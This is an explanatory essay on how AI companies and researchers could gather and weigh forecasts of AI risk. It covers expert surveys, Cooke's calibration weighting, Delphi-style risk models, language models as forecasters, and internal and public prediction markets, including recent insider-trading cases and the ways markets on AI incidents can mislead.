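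The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an early sign that the panel may also have underestimated AI progress. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, with almost eight months of the year left, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic had published the model's system card in April, and staff who were already using the model were probably better placed to forecast this than most of the panel.

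Superforecasters' views have moved towards those of the experts. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their average rating of how much AI will affect society by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, while experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. Views moved more than in the 2022 tournament, perhaps because forecasters find new models more persuasive than other people's arguments.

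The panel's question defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and asked whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Because that date is conditional, someone with exactly those beliefs would give it only a 40% chance of happening by 2050 (half of 80%).

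Twenty of the 76 industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, but no known breakdown shows their forecasts separately. The institute instead compared professions and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This suggests that people in the AI industry and academic computer scientists make similar forecasts, but staff at the leading companies could still differ from the rest of the industry. Twenty people are also too few to reveal a moderate difference. If half of them answered yes to a question, the share among all such staff could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%.

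Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* and separated them by type of work. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.57 among industry staff, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Only about 16% of respondents worked in industry, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. Because the answers are ratings rather than probabilities, they can't be checked for calibration against later events.

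### Cooke's method

If some experts have better records than others, a company could give their estimates more weight instead of taking a median. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis at Delft, developed the best-known way of doing this. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give a low figure they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle figure, and a high figure they think has a 5% chance of being too low. If an expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her low figures, 45% between her low and middle figures, 45% between her middle and high figures, and 5% above her high figures.

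Suppose three employees forecast twenty test scores, each between 0 and 100, for a new model. To keep the example simple, each employee gives the same three figures for every score.

| | Nora | Tom | Jan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high figures | 30, 50, 70 | 45, 50, 55 | 10, 50, 90 |
| Answers below low | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Answers between low and middle | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Answers between middle and high | 9 | 6 | 10 |
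| Answers above high | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.006 | 0.24 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.76 | 0.04 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.011 | 0.009 |

A calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four ranges. To score someone whose actual counts are n₁ to n₄, Cooke calculates

2[n₁ ln(n₁/1) + n₂ ln(n₂/9) + n₃ ln(n₃/9) + n₄ ln(n₄/1)],

where an empty range adds zero. For Nora this is 0.89 and for Tom 12.4. The calibration score is the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by luck, which comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Tom's 90% ranges missed eight of the twenty answers, and a calibrated person would almost never do so badly.

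The information score measures how much narrower someone's ranges are than a guess that treats every score from 0 to 100 as equally likely. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the scale that the four ranges cover, it is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄).

Jan's ranges are so wide that they are almost uninformative. Tom's are very informative but usually too narrow. Each person's weight is the product of the two scores, except that anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight. With a cutoff of 0.05, Tom gets no weight, Nora gets 98% and Jan gets 2%. If Nora, Tom and Jan put the chance of an incident at 5%, 1% and 20%, the weighted average is 5.3%, while the simple average is 8.7%.

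Cooke showed that the weights also give experts an incentive to be honest, because over a long series of questions they can expect the most weight if they report what they really believe. The reward is influence rather than money, which may appeal to an employee who cares about a release decision.

Twenty questions is a small sample, however. If Tom had answered only ten and missed in the same proportions, his calibration score would have been 0.10, and his answers would have been kept and given considerable weight. The method can also give one person almost all the weight, as it did with Nora.

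Researchers check whether the weights help by calculating them from some of the test questions and testing them on the others. Robert Clemen did this in 2008, leaving out one question at a time, and found that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that this check is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight for that question. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke split the questions in many different ways and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 more recent studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would happen less than one time in a thousand.

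This is good evidence that weighting helps on questions like the test questions, but it doesn't show that weighting helps on the questions the organisers care about most, because the answers to those are usually still unknown. A company could fairly use Nora's record on test scores to weight her forecast of another test score. To use that record to weight her forecast of a catastrophe, the company would need evidence that short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy. Researchers looked for that link in the 2022 tournament but have not yet found it.

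### Estimates in AI risk models

Most work on AI risk uses a simpler procedure, the Delphi method. Experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The rounds also expose misunderstandings without singling anybody out, whereas Anthropic held follow-up conversations only with the staff who gave worrying answers.

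*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides a danger such as AI-assisted hacking into smaller quantities: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. It uses a version of the Delphi method called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which each expert makes a private estimate, discusses the evidence with the group and then makes a second private estimate. The experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, and a computer draws thousands of random values from these ranges to produce a range for the total. Such elicitations often include calibration exercises, in which experts answer questions with known answers and see how often their ranges miss. Experts whose ranges miss too often might learn to widen them.

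Breaking a risk into parts lets experts answer questions they know something about, but multiplying their answers can magnify a small shared bias. Suppose 50 groups each attack four times a year, a successful attack causes $10 million in damage, and an attack has five steps. If each step has a 40% chance of success, about 1% of attacks succeed and the expected damage is about $20 million a year. If the experts all overestimate that chance as 50%, their estimates rise to about 3% of attacks and $63 million a year. Drawing values at random from the experts' ranges doesn't correct this if the ranges are all biased in the same direction.

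*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts gave direct estimates. They gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new measures were taken against AI risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Even assuming practical safeguards, they gave each of the 24 more than a 5% chance.

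These figures are far higher than the 0.35% that AI experts gave to a catastrophe by 2030 in the 2022 tournament, but the threshold here was much lower. An event qualified if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or damage to society on a similar scale. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so two experts could give the same percentage while imagining very different events. Saeri and colleagues also report averages rather than medians, so a very worried minority could account for part of the difference.

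The 24 figures are also hard to combine into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability, so the overall chance could be much lower. Asking the experts for that overall chance as well would have let them check whether their answers were coherent.

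Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The figures are therefore more useful for ranking risks than for deciding whether a given risk is acceptable. Many of the experts became co-authors, which rewarded them for taking part regardless of their accuracy.

### Scarce experts and language models

Few people know enough about both AI and a field such as biological weapons to estimate how one affects the other. More detailed risk models make this shortage worse. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which show how each event depends on others, and note that one limitation of these networks is the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 32 separate probabilities. A network with ten such events needs 320, more than most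 experts would have the patience to consider carefully. As one alternative, they describe asking experts for broad bands of risk instead of exact figures.

Murray and colleagues have compared language models' estimates with people's and are exploring whether the models can fill in for missing experts. On ordinary forecasting questions, the models are now good enough to take seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. But *AI forecasting in 2026* describes comparisons by the forecasting site Metaculus in which professionals led the bots by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The site's leaderboard still showed the professionals ahead of individual bots in May 2026.

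A model can also answer thousands of test questions in a day, so a company could measure the model's calibration far more precisely than an employee's, even for fairly small probabilities. The questions would have to be about events after the model's training, with outcomes its search tools couldn't find. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that models tested on already resolved questions often have access to leaked answers.

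A good score on such questions would not show that a model can forecast an unprecedented disaster, because none of the questions is about one. The company has the same problem with superforecasters. Models also learn from what experts have written, so they may repeat the experts' shared mistakes.

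## Prediction markets and what employees may bet on

An AI company could also get forecasts from its staff by letting them bet against each other on an internal prediction market. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied three of the largest corporate markets they knew of, at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, an American producer of fuels, chemicals and building materials. (The published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), doesn't name Koch.) All three markets opened before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so they are evidence about the method rather than about what AI researchers believe.

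### Three corporate markets

Anyone at Google could trade in its prediction markets. Most of the serious questions were about the company's quarterly goals, such as whether a product would launch on time or how many people would use Gmail. Ford let only staff in relevant departments trade, and they bet on weekly car sales and on whether focus groups would like new features. Koch picked 58 people to bet on outside events that affected its business, such as commodity prices and elections.

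| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Average trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | Recognition only |
| Squared error compared with experts' forecasts | About a quarter lower | About a quarter lower | 8% to 9% lower |

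The stakes were small. Google's prizes were between $25 and $100 per active trader each quarter. Traders started each quarter with equal amounts of play money and received raffle tickets in proportion to how much they had at the end. If Google had given a single prize to the richest trader, someone who was behind would have had a reason to bet everything on an event with a 2% chance, which would have pushed up the prices of improbable outcomes. Koch publicly praised its best traders, which could have had a similar effect, but its prediction-market prices showed almost no bias.

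Ford's sales market had the strongest benchmark, because the company employs experts to forecast sales. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each expert forecast with the market's forecast from just before it, and most traders couldn't see the expert forecasts. With only 78 forecasts to compare, the market's advantage could be luck (p = 0.104). The advantage of Google's market is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.00004), but its benchmark was weaker. Google had asked a product manager to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz worked out a forecast from those ranges.

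Prices at Google and Koch were also roughly calibrated, but outcomes priced below 20% happened slightly more often than their prices implied. Underestimating is the more dangerous error for anyone using a market to judge rare incidents. Ford's market on car features was badly calibrated. Features that Ford's staff disagreed about almost never appealed to a focus group, but their prices implied a fair chance that they would.

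### Optimism about one's own work

Google's staff were too optimistic about the company's projects, especially about deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that a project priced at a 50% chance of finishing on time had about a 25% chance. They found no significant optimism about product quality or demand, and traders were too pessimistic about how outside news would turn out for Google.

In Google's prediction markets, project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They were more optimistic than other traders, and their inside knowledge of the project didn't earn them higher profits. Members may have bet on their own projects to impress managers or because they sincerely believed in them. Experienced engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. New hires were also too optimistic, perhaps because they mistook goals for forecasts. Google officially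 advised setting goals that teams would meet 65% of the time.

Traders' moods also seem to have affected prices. When Google's share price rose by 2%, the market prices of good outcomes rose by three or four percentage points, and the effect faded within two days. This pattern is hard to explain as strategic trading. An earlier paper on the same markets, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly correlated trades. Google's 1,465 traders therefore held far fewer than 1,465 independent opinions.

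The optimism in Google's markets had almost disappeared by September 2007. Traders with good records bet against it, and people who lost tended to stop trading. An AI company could hope for a similar improvement on questions about launch dates and test scores, but it has less reason to expect one on questions about serious incidents. Google's traders got results every quarter for two and a half years. If an AI company has no serious incident over a period that long, a trader who wrongly thinks incidents are impossible will make money every quarter and gain influence over the price.

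### Why managers closed markets that worked

A senior Google executive told a company meeting that the company had failed for six quarters to fill an important post, and that the internal market had predicted this. He joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Google changed its plans and made the hire that quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may not have wanted an early measure of their own performance, or they may have already known about the trouble and worried about morale. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record of corporate markets as mixed. A mixed record is consistent with good forecasts, because companies can close accurate markets.

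A market that forecasts bad news can also create inside information. If its price shows that an important product will probably fail, the company may have to stop its staff from trading its shares or tell investors early. Google's prediction markets covered over 60% of its quarterly goals, but not those that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions. A publicly traded AI company would face the same problem with a market on whether its model will cause a serious incident, since a rise in the forecast probability from 1% to 15% could move the share price.

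### Staff who bet on public markets

AI company staff can also find questions about their employers on Polymarket and Kalshi, two large public prediction markets where people bet real money. In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information to bet on such markets. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which relies on Wired's reporting, the company didn't name the employee.

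Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, flagged 77 bets from 60 accounts that appeared to come from people with inside knowledge of OpenAI. Some were on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Another group of 13 accounts, all opened less than 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove who owned the accounts. Some people may have followed rumours or copied other bets.

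A case at Google involves more money. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused a Google software engineer of using confidential search data to bet on Polymarket (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he risked about $2.75 million on markets related to that data and made about $1.2 million. The alleged bets were on which celebrities would top Google's annual search rankings, according to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, filed a civil complaint on the same day. The engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

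The Next Web (2026) reports that Polymarket had put the winning celebrity's chances at almost zero. If the allegations are true, at least one person could look up the answer while the price was that low. A low price on an AI incident could be equally misleading if the people who know about the danger aren't trading.

Employees who do trade improve the price by using information that belongs to their employer. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised this effect in 2025, telling Axios that the site creates a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". That incentive has a drawback even for someone who cares only about accuracy. Suppose an engineer discovers that outsiders have stolen a model, and the public market gives such a theft a 2% chance. Each share she buys at 2 cents will pay $1 once the theft becomes public, but the price will jump as soon as she tells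 anyone. She therefore gains by trading before she reports the theft, even though the company needs to know immediately.

### The rules in late 2026

Before the dismissal, OpenAI updated its policy to explicitly ban staff from betting with confidential information, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other organisations in March and found that few had explicit rules about prediction markets. Google didn't comment. It is unclear whether Anthropic has a specific rule.

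More employers have since restricted their staff's bets. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* reports that the data storage maker Seagate banned its staff from speculating on the company, though such bans were still uncommon. Haque (2026) found in *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?* that at least half of the largest American banks limited their employees' personal bets by November. Apple restricted its staff's betting in the same month, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

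OpenAI's wording, as Gizmodo quotes it, prohibits using confidential information for personal gain, so it doesn't seem to rule out a bet based only on public facts. But a researcher who has seen unpublished test results can't forget them when she forecasts her own company's next model. A ban on all bets about the employer, like Seagate's, is easier to follow and enforce.

The exchanges have become stricter too. Kalshi bans insider trading, and early in 2026 it penalised a video editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast. He traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success, according to Pollard's *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee* (2026). *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that in October Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named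 the next White House press secretary.

Courts have not settled how far the law reaches. Law360's *Soldier's Maduro Raid Betting Case Set For December Trial* describes the "novel" prosecution of an American soldier accused of betting on the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro with advance knowledge of it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026) that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices share trading, has suggested it may also claim authority over contracts on events at particular companies. If it does, an AI researcher who bets on her employer could face action from two regulators and lose her job.

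### Internal markets with small prizes

An internal market avoids the breach of duty because the company asks for the information and keeps it internal. It also doesn't need large payments. Koch paid nothing and had the best-calibrated prices of the three firms, although its traders had years of practice and no influence over the events they bet on.

Google and Microsoft, which both develop AI, have run internal prediction markets. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) notes that Google had recently started a new one. There is no public evidence that either company has used such a market to inform a decision about AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have no publicly known internal markets.

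Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) points out that the internal trials at Google, Microsoft and the CIA were all small, which is a problem because markets become more accurate as more people bet. Koch's results show that 57 keen traders can be enough for questions about the economy. An AI company could probably find that many people to forecast a test score, but it might have only a dozen who know anything useful about a secret safeguard, and most of them might have built the safeguard.

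An AI company could let staff from other teams trade alongside the people who built the system, and give both groups the same test results. It could also record who makes each trade, because Google could detect its project teams' optimism only by linking trades to job assignments. Managers should not see the names, or staff will worry about betting against their boss's project.

### Markets on AI incidents

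In 2026 the AI researcher Samuel Albanie called for prediction markets on AI incidents. At least two already existed on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. It is unclear whether any new ones followed his call. Public markets have plenty of traders, but most are interested in other things. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly trading and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

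The Manifold questions also show how hard it is to define an incident. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* also counts an incident that kills 100 people, but excludes cases where people merely use AI as a tool. A campaign that people start but an AI largely leads counts, and the organiser will cancel all the bets if a case falls somewhere in between. *Will there be an AI loss of control* requires at least $100 million of damage by the end of 2026 and excludes both human misuse and systems that worked as designed. Suppose traders see a 4% chance of an AI-related disaster of that size, but expect the organiser to blame human misuse in half of the possible cases. The price should then be 2%, and someone who reads it as the chance of a disaster will underestimate that chance by half.

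Thin trading makes low prices unreliable even when the question is clear. Suppose a market will settle in a year, and a trader is certain there will be no incident and could earn 4% interest elsewhere. A share that pays $1 if she is right is worth about 96 cents to her today. She won't buy it for 97 cents, so the price of a share that pays $1 if there is an incident can stay at 3 cents, even if every trader thinks the chance is zero. The exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' deposits.

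Pushing a low price up is also cheap. With an automated market maker of the kind Ford and Koch used, set so that moving a price from 50% to 60% costs $223, moving a price from 1% to 5% costs only $41. A colleague who is sure that 1% was right can reverse the move, but she would have to stake about $1,610 for an expected profit of $25. An activist who wants to alarm the public could therefore distort a quiet market at little cost, and few people would bother to correct it.

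A busier market is harder to manipulate this way, but it gives traders a stronger reason to influence the event itself. If an engineer can buy 50,000 shares at 2 cents each, she will collect $50,000 if an incident happens, and she may be able to cause one or neglect to prevent it. In a thin market, her own purchases would drive the price up long before she had that many shares. Launch dates are easier to influence, since someone who has bet on a later date can delay the launch by finding one more bug. Sabotage isn't worth it for a $100 prize, which is a good reason to keep prizes in internal markets small.

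Visible prices can also reveal secrets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 bets on improbable outcomes on Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious accounts in markets on military events. It warns that if speculators can spot insiders' bets and act on them in real time, foreign militaries can do the same. A rival watching the browser market could have guessed OpenAI's launch date from the new accounts. Inside a company, a spy on the staff who saw a sudden rise in the price of "someone steals the model this month" could infer that the security team had noticed something. The company could limit the market to people who already have access to the information, but it would then have fewer traders.

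A recorded price may also create legal exposure. If the internal market price implied a 15% chance of an incident and the company released the model anyway, people harmed by it could use the price as evidence that the company knew the risk. They could use percentages recorded in a staff survey in the same way. This legal exposure gives managers a reason to prefer vague words such as "low", so a regulator who wants better numbers might have to require them.

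The price can mislead managers even if everyone trades honestly. In a decision market, the organiser cancels all bets if the company doesn't take the decision in question. Suppose that, before a final safety test, staff bet on whether a model will cause an incident if the company releases it. They think the test is equally likely to show a 1% risk or a 9% risk, and expect the company to release the model only if the risk is 1%. Bets will count only in that case, so the price will be 1%. If managers take this as proof that the model is safe and skip the test, they will be accepting a 5% risk. They can avoid this mistake by opening the market only after traders have seen the test result.
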